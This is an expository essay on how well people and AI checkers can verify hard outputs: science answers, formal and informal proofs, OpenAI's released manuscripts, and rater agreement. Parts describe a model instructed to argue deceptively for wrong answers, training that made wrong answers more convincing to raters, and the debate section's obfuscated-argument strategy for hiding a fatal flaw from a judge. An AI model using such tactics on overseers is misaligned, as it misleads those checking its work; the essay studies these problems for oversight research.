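GPQA (Rein et al., 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much expertise matters on hard science questions. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% correctly. People with similar training in other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent over half an hour per question on average. Random guessing would give 25%.

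These people had to answer the questions themselves, which may be harder than checking someone else's answer. Rein and colleagues also favoured questions that non-experts got wrong, especially in a subset of 198 called GPQA Diamond, so the gap between experts and non-experts would be smaller on ordinary science questions. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) lists scores of about 94–95% on Diamond for recent models, which leaves GPQA little room to measure further progress in AI systems. A non-expert can now get an answer that is very likely right, but may still be unable to tell when it is wrong.

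Sedoc and colleagues tested whether one language model can spot another's wrong answers without an answer key. The answering model gives its choice and three to five supporting claims. In each of up to 12 rounds, the checking model accepts the argument, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim. An answer counts as accepted only if the answering model never changed it.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, a later paper by the same three researchers, recalculates the results in Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026). The table gives the new figures for GPQA Diamond and for 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is harder. The last column is the accuracy of accepted answers minus the accuracy of all other answers.

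| Answering model / checking model | Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | +42 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Claude Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | −7 points |
| GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | +28 points |

On the harder test, Haiku accepted wrong answers at least as readily as right ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that it challenged claims it vaguely recognised and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between its acceptance rates for right and wrong answers runs from −13.9 to +0.1 points, so its verdicts may have been uninformative rather than misleading. Errors in the answer key could also hide part of a real gap, since FutureHouse's experts disputed 29% of the exam's chemistry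 and biology answers. But GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a large gap on the same questions, so the key can't be the whole explanation. That comparison doesn't isolate the checker's knowledge, though, because both the checker and the model being checked were different.

A checker can find some errors without knowing the subject. In a chemistry derivation, one wrong sign can invalidate every later step, and a checker can find it by asking how each step follows from the last. But if the answering model misremembers a fact, the checker has to know that fact to catch the error. Sedoc and colleagues see this difference in the results of GPT-5.4-mini, a small checker whose accuracy gap on GPQA Diamond was 46 points in chemistry but only 10 in physics.

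That evidence is weak. Going by the percentages, the answering model got about 36 of the 93 chemistry questions wrong but only about 4 of the 86 physics questions, which is too few to show whether the checker can catch mistakes in physics. The checker was also very strict in chemistry, where it accepted no wrong answers but only about 15 of the 57 right ones.

Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers are right, as the later paper points out. A collapsing gap therefore can't warn users without an answer key that the task is beyond the checker's ability, although Sedoc and colleagues conclude that it can. The researchers had the key, so they could see that Haiku's verdicts had become useless. A user with only the verdicts would have seen Haiku accept about 31% of the answers, but could not have known that these were no better than the rest.

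Haiku did better against deliberate deception than its results on the harder exam might suggest. In two further tests on GPQA Diamond, Sonnet had the right answer but argued for a wrong one. Haiku accepted 6% of these arguments, and 9% when Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence against a smaller model. That difference could easily be due to chance. In both tests, Sonnet was following instructions and hadn't been trained against Haiku's verdicts. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, by contrast, training made wrong answers more convincing to the human raters.

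### How reliably a person carries out a check

Someone who understands a check can still get it wrong by misreading a number or losing track halfway through. Zhang and colleagues model the chance that a person carries out a check correctly as

p = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ / r(ξ))

Here e is the effort spent, ℓ is the cognitive load (how much the person has to read and keep in mind), and ξ is the person's expertise and access to tools. More effort never lowers f, and more expertise never lowers f or r. If f = 1 and ℓ = 0.2, a novice with r = 1 carries out the check correctly 82% of the time, and an expert with r = 4 does so 95% of the time.

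If a wrong claim passes a correctly executed check with probability at most q, it passes the person's check with probability at most

1 − p(1 − q)

Even for an exact check, where q is zero, the limit is 18% for the novice and 5% for the expert. In one of the paper's examples, a person checks the product of two matrices by multiplying them again. With the assumed effort and load, the person does this correctly 93.8% of the time, so the limit on false acceptance is 6.2%. Halving the assumed load lowers the limit to 3.4%.

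These limits are guarantees only if p holds whatever the producer does. A producer could arrange accurate evidence so that the reader is likely to make a mistake.

The study had no human participants, and all its values for effort, load and expertise are assumptions. The model helps separate a weak check from one that people perform badly, but it doesn't establish how large either problem is. Zhang and colleagues also cite research on fact-checking in which language models' explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

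### Twelve referees and a formal proof

Even experts with full access can fail to reach a verdict. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74% of space, the share that a grocer's stack of oranges fills. The proof, to which his student Samuel Ferguson contributed, consisted of about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs, data and results.

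*Annals of Mathematics* appointed 12 referees to check Hales's proof. After four years of work, their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. The editor wrote to Hales that the referees had run out of energy. The journal published the proof in 2005. In the model above, the referees had plenty of expertise, but the load exceeded the effort they could give. Other mathematicians couldn't rerun the referees' judgement, so they had to trust it or check the proof again from the start.

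Hales started the Flyspeck project to produce a formal proof. The team completed it in 2014 using two proof assistants, HOL Light and Isabelle, and described it in the 22-author paper *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017). Checking one large collection of inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours. Anyone with enough computer time can now repeat the check without knowing any geometry. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses Kepler's conjecture and that the results from the two proof assistants fit together, but this requires far less reading than checking the original proof.

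The team formalised a reworked version of the argument and corrected mistakes in the original text. Flyspeck therefore confirmed the theorem and the referees' overall belief in it, but not every line they had read.

### The release of 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented an AI system's attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that they were hard to verify without expert review. By August, the company had formal proofs of ten other results, and it took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof.

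The next release was much larger. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, mostly produced by a model it hadn't released. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Anyone can check these proofs by running Lean, but specialists still have to judge whether the formal statements match the manuscripts' claims and whether the results are new.

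If each of the 372 problems has one main result, about 216 have no Lean proof. If two referees each spent a week on every one of those, which is far less refereeing than Hales's proof received, the work would take 432 weeks, or more than eight years of one person's time. It would also need referees from different fields, because a number theorist can't simply take over a proof about operator algebras.

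Some specialists have struggled to understand manuscripts even on problems they know. According to Infobae, the mathematician Melissa Lee described a colleague who couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing "AI garbage", while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other authors better. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but expects errors, possibly serious ones, among those without Lean proofs.

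OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 other manuscripts.

Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems. If outsiders found the sign error, that would be good evidence that they can check at least some of this work quickly. Three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn so far, but the number with errors could be much higher.

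The table compares who can check each part of the two cases.

| Part of the work | Who can check it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Hales's written argument and calculations | Specialists | Referees 99% certain; some calculations uncertified |
| Formal proof of the Kepler conjecture | Anyone with enough computer time | Theorem confirmed |
| OpenAI's results with Lean proofs | Anyone, for the logical steps; specialists, for meaning and novelty | Formal proofs available; assessment continuing |
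| OpenAI's results without Lean proofs | Specialists in each field | Mostly unconfirmed |
| How OpenAI's model produced the results | OpenAI | No independent confirmation |

In the last row, checkers lack access rather than knowledge. OpenAI says that it gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. But it didn't publish the prompts or name the model, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so outsiders can't repeat the process. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

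A correct proof doesn't show where its ideas came from. After OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on it, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Lean can check every step of such a solution, but resolving the dispute would take evidence such as access logs and dated drafts.

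## Step-by-step checks: locality and decomposition

Lean can check a long proof step by step because each step depends only on a rule and the lines it cites. Suppose a formal proof contains these three lines:

1. If n is divisible by 4, then n is even.
2. n is divisible by 4.
3. n is even (from lines 1 and 2).

Checking line 3 of a proof requires only lines 1 and 2 and the rule that "if A then B" and "A" together give "B". The check doesn't depend on whether lines 1 and 2 are true, because other checks cover those. If every line passes, the conclusion follows, so no separate check of how the lines combine is needed.

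A report that recommends a new tram line can reach the wrong conclusion even if every sentence in it is correct. One chapter might value commuters' saved time at £40 million, and another might value the rise in house prices along the route at £30 million. Both figures could be right, but house prices rise partly because the commute gets shorter, so adding the two figures counts some of the benefit twice. The report might also never mention that a bus lane would do the same job for a tenth of the price, and a reader who checks one sentence at a time can't notice what is missing. *Rethinking Verifiability* observes that parts of a problem can be easier to verify than the whole. Here, anyone can check the sums in each chapter, but it is harder to tell whether the tram is a good idea.

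### The arithmetic of 200 steps

Suppose a 200-step proof has one bad step. Someone who checks ten steps at random finds it 5% of the time, and would have to check 190 steps for a 95% chance of finding it. Spot checks work better when mistakes are common. With ten bad steps, ten checks find at least one of them 41% of the time. Spot checks can therefore reveal a careless producer, but they can't establish that a proof is right, because a single bad step can invalidate it.

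Checking every step solves this problem but creates another if the checker makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly rejects 1% of good steps, and its errors are independent. A correct proof passes only if all 200 steps pass, which has a probability of

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

To pass 90% of correct proofs, the checker could wrongly reject only about one good step in 1,900.

The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. A 1% error rate means an average of two wrong rejections per correct 200-step proof. No proofs would pass if each had exactly two wrong rejections, while 99% would pass if all the wrong rejections fell in the other 1%.

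### Spreading an error through the proof

Ten spot checks will probably miss an error that is in only one place. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora, Madhu Sudan and others proved in 1992, shows that re-encoding the proof avoids this problem. The new version is only polynomially longer, and the checker reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correctly encoded proof always passes. If no valid proof exists, the checker rejects whatever the producer writes with probability at least one half. Ten independent rounds reduce the chance of a false acceptance to at most 1 in 1,024. In 1997, Johan Håstad showed that three bits per round are enough if the checker may reject a tiny share of correct proofs and accept false claims very slightly more than half the time.

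In a simplified example of how an error can spread, each of the 200 steps gets a 0 if it is right and a 1 if it is wrong. A separate coin toss for each step decides whether to include it, and the checker asks whether the included steps contain an odd number of 1s. The answer is always no if every step is right, and yes exactly half the time if any step is wrong. When only one step is wrong, this single question is as likely to catch the error as checking 100 steps picked at random.

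The checker doesn't know the 0s and 1s and can't trust the producer to report them. In the simplest constructions, the producer writes a large table recording whether each set of bits in the proof has an odd or even number of 1s, and the checker tests whether the table is consistent. For example, the entries for two sets determine the entry for the bits that belong to exactly one of them. A producer who falsifies many entries is likely to fail these tests, and falsifying only a few gains little because the checker rarely reads them. A table covering every subset of 200 bits would have 2²⁰⁰ entries, so the full theorem needs more compact encodings.

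None of this helps with the tram report, because a producer can re-encode only an argument that is already formal. Re-encoding also can't correct a formal statement that has the wrong meaning.

### Finding the bad step in an informal proof

People and language models mostly write proofs in ordinary language, where no fixed rule settles whether a step is valid, so a person or another model has to check each step. Training a model on verdicts about its steps is called process supervision. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared process supervision with rewarding only final answers on school math word problems. The two methods gave similar final-answer accuracy, but producing sound reasoning required feedback on the steps or a learned checker that imitated such feedback. Their best results reduced the share of correct answers reached through faulty reasoning from the previous best of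 14.0% to 3.4%.

In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 judgments of individual solution steps for harder competition math problems. They used a checker trained on step judgments to choose among many attempts at each problem. It chose an attempt with the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a checker trained on final answers.

A checker can pick good final answers without being able to say which step is wrong. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether checkers can identify wrong steps. Three language models answered 80 recent competition problems, and mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps in 200 of the solutions. A step counted as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct at every step.

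The researchers then asked 29 models to find the first bad step in each solution or say that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and on correct ones, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer. GPT-5 scored 70 when asked for the first bad step, and 76 when it judged every step and the researchers took the first one it rejected. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, though it had scored 58 on ProcessBench, an older and easier test. Its averages imply that it recognised about 98% of correct solutions but located the first error in only about 1% of flawed ones. Weak checkers generally passed almost every step.

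These data also allow a rough test of the independence assumption. GPT-5's averages imply that it accepted at most 94% of the right steps. Solutions averaged about nine steps, so if its errors were independent, it would have passed no more than about 59% of the fully correct solutions, but it passed at least 86%. Correct solutions may have been shorter than average, which would explain some of the difference. The wrong rejections probably also clustered in solutions that already contained a mistake, where a checker might reject good steps along with bad ones.

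### Newer tests, and what splitting a proof adds

Several groups have since tested stronger models and tried to make steps easier to judge. In *FaithSieve*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) split proofs into small inferences and check some of them in Lean. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a proof as self-contained modules, still in ordinary language. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected experts' detailed verdicts on proofs in university and doctoral mathematics. The percentages below measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the checkers.

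| Proofs | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 350 on olympiad-style problems (Wang and colleagues) | Name the first bad step or say there is none | GPT-5.4 alone: 72.3%; with splitting and Lean: 81.4% |
| 200 on university-level problems (Wang and colleagues) | The same | GPT-5.4 alone: 75.0%; with splitting and Lean: 84.5% |
| 888 in advanced mathematics (Kong and colleagues) | Reject an invalid proof for the right reason | Best model: 55.8% |
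| 100 research papers with 109 known errors (Barkallah and colleagues) | Locate the errors | About 60% found in eight runs |
| 16 AI-written research proofs with 24 errors (Barkallah and colleagues) | Find and explain the errors | GPT-5.5 alone: 54%; with modules: 66% |

Wang and colleagues' system checks a proof's inferences separately because Lean can otherwise miss a bad step. Suppose a student writes "x = 2, so x² = 5, so x² > 3". If Lean checks only whether x = 2 implies x² > 3, the proof will succeed and the false middle step will go undetected. Since Lean checks take a lot of computing, a language model first scores how suspicious each inference looks, and the system concentrates the Lean checks on the earliest suspicious one and a few before it. These guided spot checks can do far better than random ones if the scores are reasonably accurate.

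The researchers credit much of the improvement to splitting, because GPT-5.4's accuracy fell to 60.9% when they removed it and kept the rest of the system. But GPT-5.4 scored 72.3% with no system, so the other parts probably lowered its accuracy once the small inferences were missing. A fairer test keeps the splitting and removes Lean. GPT-5.4 then scored 73.4%, only about a point higher than with no system, while Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, rose from 53.7% to 71.1%. Splitting alone therefore seems to help weak checkers much more than strong ones. GPT-4o, an old model, wrote all these proofs, so their errors may have been easier to find than a current model's.

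In the rewritten proofs of Barkallah and colleagues, each module states its premises, its conclusion and an argument connecting them. Modules may cite other modules, but not in a circle. If modules stay short and cite few others, the text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof, although the number of checks does. In one olympiad solution, an early result established that a set can't contain both d and −d. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero members have the same sign, but the set {1, −2} meets the first condition and not the second. The checker found the error when the early result and the later step were side by side in one module.

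Judging the original steps one at a time, without the rewriting, worked less well. A step in ordinary prose often relies on a definition from two pages earlier, so someone has to add that context before the step can be checked on its own. This rewriting can introduce errors. The modules also don't prevent false alarms. On the 16 research proofs, nearly a quarter of the errors the system reported matched none that the expert referees had found.

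Naming the first bad step may be the wrong task, because a proof can have a typo in step 3 and a fatal gap in step 12. Kong and colleagues therefore asked experts to mark fatal and repairable errors separately. They also checked whether a model's reasons matched the experts'. GPT-5.5 in its strongest setting rejected 73% of invalid proofs, but only 55% for the right reason.

Kong and colleagues suggest that models miss errors that need "global scrutiny of an argument rather than local validity checks", but their data don't show that most of the missed errors were global. They cite the finding that nearly 90% of the 112 invalid proofs accepted by GPT-5.5 had reasoning errors (74) or structural errors (25). Structural errors, such as an incomplete argument, often require a view of the whole proof. But the reasoning errors include false claims and miscalculations as well as circular arguments,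 and a checker can often find a miscalculation by looking at one line.

Their own checker's errors also aren't independent. A single pass accepted 81.4% of the valid proofs in a test set of 94 proofs. Requiring eight passes to all accept a proof lowered that only to 79.4%, because the passes mostly objected to the same proofs. If the passes' errors had been independent, the figure would have fallen to 19%.

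A checker can also examine every step and still lack the knowledge to judge one of them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) applies a strict step checker to 21 research-level proofs. The checker failed to verify three valid proofs and had trouble with flawed ones that presented false facts in a rigorous-looking form. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) reports that long proofs are harder to check, especially when several steps depend on one another.

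### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A checker can read all 200 steps of a proof, but some arguments are too long for that. If a claim rests on ten subclaims, each of those on ten more, and so on for six levels, the bottom level has a million claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be short in a form that an AI system can judge but too long for the system to write out in a form that people can judge.

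Debate protocols avoid checking every subclaim by following one path through the argument. One AI system splits its claim into subclaims, an opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim that a human judge can settle. If each claim splits into ten subclaims, a judge working through six levels follows six disputes instead of reading a million claims.

This works if the opponent knows which subclaim is false. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater can often make an argument whose fatal error is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and had no solution.

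For example, let N be the product of two secret primes of about 300 digits each. A standard test quickly shows that N isn't prime, but doesn't reveal a factor. A dishonest debater claims that N is prime because no whole number from 2 to √N divides it, and splits this range into ten parts that are equally likely to contain a factor. The opponent knows that one of the ten subclaims is false, but can't tell which without factoring N, and there is no known practical way to do that with ordinary computers. The opponent has to guess, with a one in ten chance of being right at each split, and it takes about 300 splits to get down to single numbers. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a number that doesn't divide N.

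In this case, the opponent could show the judge the test. Other false claims may have no test that exposes them so quickly. The judge also can't accept "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a refutation, because a dishonest opponent could say that about a correct argument. Re-encoding the argument as in the PCP theorem would spread the error, but someone would first have to write out the whole argument formally.

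### Estimates instead of refutations

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the opponent an easier job. One debater, the prover, still splits the claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover then chooses a subclaim and bets that its estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that subclaim. Apart from a weight for each round, the prover's gain is

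A · (z − p)

Here p is the estimate, z is 1 if the subclaim turns out to be true and 0 if false, and A is +1 for a bet that the estimate is too low and −1 for a bet that it is too high.

For N, the estimator can give each of the ten parts a 90% chance of containing no factor. If the prover bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. To gain on average, it would need information about where the factor is. Ten independent claims that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true, so the judge has little reason to believe that N is prime.

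In theory, an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, under certain assumptions. The main one is stability: small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not change the conclusion much. Suppose an honest prover's argument requires 100 subclaims to all be true, and they are, but the estimator gives each a probability of 99%. Together they look only 37% likely, and the prover gains just 0.01 by betting against any one estimate. If the argument instead required only most of 100 separate pieces of evidence to hold, the same estimates would barely affect it. Long chains of deduction are therefore a poor fit for this protocol, even though they are ideal for Lean.

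The protocol does more to prevent false acceptances than false rejections, because an honest prover can lose if a true claim has no stable argument. It also requires a judge who is right about the lowest-level claims and debaters who play well, and a proof that a good enough estimator exists doesn't show how to train one.

### Measuring how local an output is

Majumdar offers a way to measure locality itself. A language model's output is a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The dependency kernel is a table with an entry for each pair of tokens:

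K(t, t′) = I(y_t ; y_t′ | all the other tokens, X)

Each entry in the table measures how much information one token gives about another, given the request X and the rest of the output. The table is banded if only nearby tokens have sizeable entries, and dense if distant ones do too. Majumdar expects code to be roughly banded, because brackets and data types mostly constrain nearby tokens, with a few exceptions such as a variable used far from its definition. Creative writing should be dense, because rhyme, metaphor and tone connect distant passages. This would fit Majumdar's division of tasks into verifiable and unverifiable ones.

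The measurements used 500 samples from each of five datasets, with at most 32 tokens (roughly two dozen words) per sample. Code and school mathematics gave banded or block-shaped tables, while news summaries and stories gave dense tables with smaller entries. Samples this short can't show whether a story's ending depends on its opening, or whether a function depends on another 200 lines away.

Majumdar also measured a simpler quantity than the kernel, one that doesn't condition on the other tokens, because conditioning would need far more data. The two quantities can differ completely. Suppose you toss a coin nine times, write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and add a tenth digit that makes the number of 1s even. Any two of the ten digits are independent on their own, so the simpler quantity is zero for every pair. But given the other eight digits, each digit in a pair determines the other,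 so the kernel has its maximum value, one bit, for every pair. Majumdar argues that the substitution doesn't change which tasks look banded and which look dense. That may be true of ordinary text, but it isn't true in general.

The coin example also shows that an output with a dense kernel can be easy to check, since anyone can count the 1s. A rhyme scheme connects distant words, but a reader can confirm it at a glance. However, a one-word answer to "Will this program ever stop?" has no distant tokens to depend on, and no procedure can check all such answers. A local check can also miss faults in code, as TimSort's check of its last three runs did.

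Majumdar's theorem on how errors build up leaves open the possibility that tasks with banded kernels and tasks with dense ones get worse at the same rate. The theorem uses a factor γ(L) for how much earlier mistakes reduce the chance of an acceptable output of L tokens. For a banded kernel, γ(L) is at least e^(−c₁L), and for a dense one it is at most 2e^(−c₂L), where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. But by definition γ(L) is at least e^(−L/2) for any kernel, so the banded bound holds for every task when c₁ = 1/2.

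A further result is that checking during writing slows this decline, assuming a perfect checker that finds and corrects deviations. Majumdar argues informally that such a checker is feasible for code but not for poetry, where the quality of a line depends on lines the model hasn't written yet. This is a good reason not to judge an unfinished poem. A reader can judge whether a finished poem's tone is consistent, though other readers may disagree.

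## Agreement studies: what disagreement among raters shows

Disagreement alone doesn't show that a question is a matter of taste. Doctors disagree about biopsies, as readers do about poems, but a biopsy usually has a right answer. Disagreement is also hard to measure, because raters who guess will still agree some of the time.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose two raters each accept 90 of 100 outputs. They both accept 82, both reject 2, and split on the other 16. Raw agreement, the share of outputs on which they give the same verdict, is 84%.

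That sounds good, but if each had accepted 90 outputs at random, they would both accept 81 on average and both reject 1, for a chance agreement of 82%. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far raw agreement p_o exceeds chance agreement p_e, as a share of the most it could:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It is low here because raters who accept nearly everything agree on most outputs by chance, which leaves only 18 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement. If each rater accepted 50 outputs and they still agreed on 84, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.68.

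The low kappa reflects a real problem, not a defect in the statistic. Of the 10 outputs that the first rater rejects, the second rejects only 2, and chance alone would give 1. This is a concern for anyone who relies on these raters to catch bad outputs, though the 16% disagreement rate is enough for someone who only wants to know how often a second opinion would differ.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected by chance, D_e:

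α = 1 − D_o / D_e

The observed disagreement, D_o, is 0.16. The expected disagreement, D_e, is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from all 200 differ. With 180 acceptances and 20 rejections, D_e is 0.181, so alpha, which is 1 − D_o/D_e, is 0.12. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. It can also count scores of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 10.

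Medical benchmarks often use macro-F1, which *ClinConsensus* (2026) describes. For each verdict, F1 is twice the number of outputs on which both raters gave it, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. In the example, this is 164/180, or 0.91, for acceptances and 4/20, or 0.20, for rejections. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.56. The same 100 outputs score 84%, 0.11, 0.12 or 0.56, depending on the measure.

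### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. In 2014 its chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, sent about 10% of the papers to two separate committees, an experiment they revisit in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version from 2021, in which the committees didn't know about the experiment. The kappas below are calculated from the counts.

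| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In both years, a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. In 24 of the 2021 splits, both committees were internally unanimous. Beygelzimer and colleagues find no sign that reviewing became more arbitrary as the conference grew. But the 580 papers in 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Without those, the committees split on 26.6% of papers and kappa is 0.31. With or without them, the difference from 2014 is small compared with the uncertainty.

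The committees agreed even less about which papers to highlight. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or highlighted posters and the other chose 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. Raw agreement was about 95%, because both committees passed over nearly every paper, but kappa was only 0.08.

Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into a part shared by everyone who reviewed the paper, the reviewer's general leniency, and a personal opinion of that paper. After they removed leniency, the shared and personal parts had almost equal variance (1.28 and 1.27), so two reviewers' scores should have a correlation of about 0.50. They regard this as consistent with the correlation of 0.55 between the two committees' average scores. But each committee had at least three reviewers per paper. If their personal opinions were independent, the averages should have had a correlation of at least

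1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3) = 0.75

One possible explanation is that reviewers on the same committee influenced each other. The model would then count an opinion that spread within one committee as part of the paper's shared score.

### Professionals judging the work of AI systems

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI systems' answers to health questions. Physicians decided whether an answer met a criterion, such as one for handling a possible emergency. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and 94% of cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians.

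The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. They judged that the answer met the criterion 77% of the time, so chance agreement is about 65% and kappa is roughly 0.37. This kappa is close to the NeurIPS figures, but that doesn't show that medicine and machine learning are equally contentious, because the NeurIPS figures come from committees judging whole papers and this one comes from individuals judging single criteria.

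Differences in physicians' leniency accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as noise in physicians' judgement. This overstates the noise because the remainder also includes real differences in quality that physicians agree on. Two verdicts on the same case differed about 22% of the time, so disagreement accounts for a variance of 0.11 out of a total of 0.18, or about 61%.

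GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers work from 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare AI models' work with a human expert's on 220 tasks, without labels showing which was which. A comparison took over an hour on average. The score H was 1 if the professional preferred the model's work, 0 for the expert's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement was the average of

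1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two professionals agreed 70.8% of the time by this measure, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with a professional 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues don't correct for chance because they consider statistics like kappa less suitable for ordered scores, though Krippendorff's alpha and weighted kappa can both handle such scores. Without a correction, 70.8% is hard to interpret. Graders who picked one of the three scores at random would reach 56%, and those who called every comparison a tie would reach 100%.

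An automated grader can also agree with human graders more often than they agree with each other. Suppose there are no ties, every comparison has a right answer, and graders err independently. Two equally good professionals who agree 70.8% of the time are then each right about 82% of the time, so a perfect grader would agree with each of them about 82% of the time. A grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time would be right about 74% of the time, so the five-point gap in agreement between it and the professionals would correspond to an eight-point gap in accuracy.

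Several 2026 benchmarks report similar comparisons. *MKA* (2026) applies GDPval's formula to pass-or-fail verdicts on individual criteria in professional tasks. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compares scores for work on business cases. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts rate conversations that test conflict resolution and project management.

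| What the raters judged | Measure | Person and person | Person and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health answers, by criterion (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Macro-F1 | 0.57–0.73, depending on the theme | 0.71 |
| Professional work as a whole (Patwardhan and colleagues) | Average of 1 − the difference in scores | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| Professional work, by criterion (*MKA*) | The same | 99.8% | 96.2% |
| Business cases (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*) | Share of scores within ten points of each other | 46.7% | 40% |
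| Conversations (*Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*) | Kappa | 0.45–0.64, after several rounds of training | Similar |

Most of these rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked. GDPval and MKA share a formula, but their figures don't show which kind of work has clearer right answers. MKA's raters answered narrow yes-or-no questions, while GDPval's decided which piece of work was better overall. Narrow criteria probably make agreement easier, but they can reduce coverage, since a report can meet every criterion and still be badly argued.

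Agreement also depends on the outputs. In GDPval, raters agreed most about the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from an expert's. As models improve, the same professionals may therefore agree less on the same tasks.

### What agreement can bound

Classical test theory, a traditional theory of psychological testing, treats a rating X as a true score T plus an error E. Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from true scores:

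ρ = var(T) / var(X)

Let Y be any criterion that the rating might predict, such as whether an output is right. If the error has no correlation with T or Y, then

corr(X, Y) = √ρ · corr(T, Y) ≤ √ρ

because no correlation can exceed 1. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a personality questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, whose scores can't have a correlation above 0.63 with any criterion.

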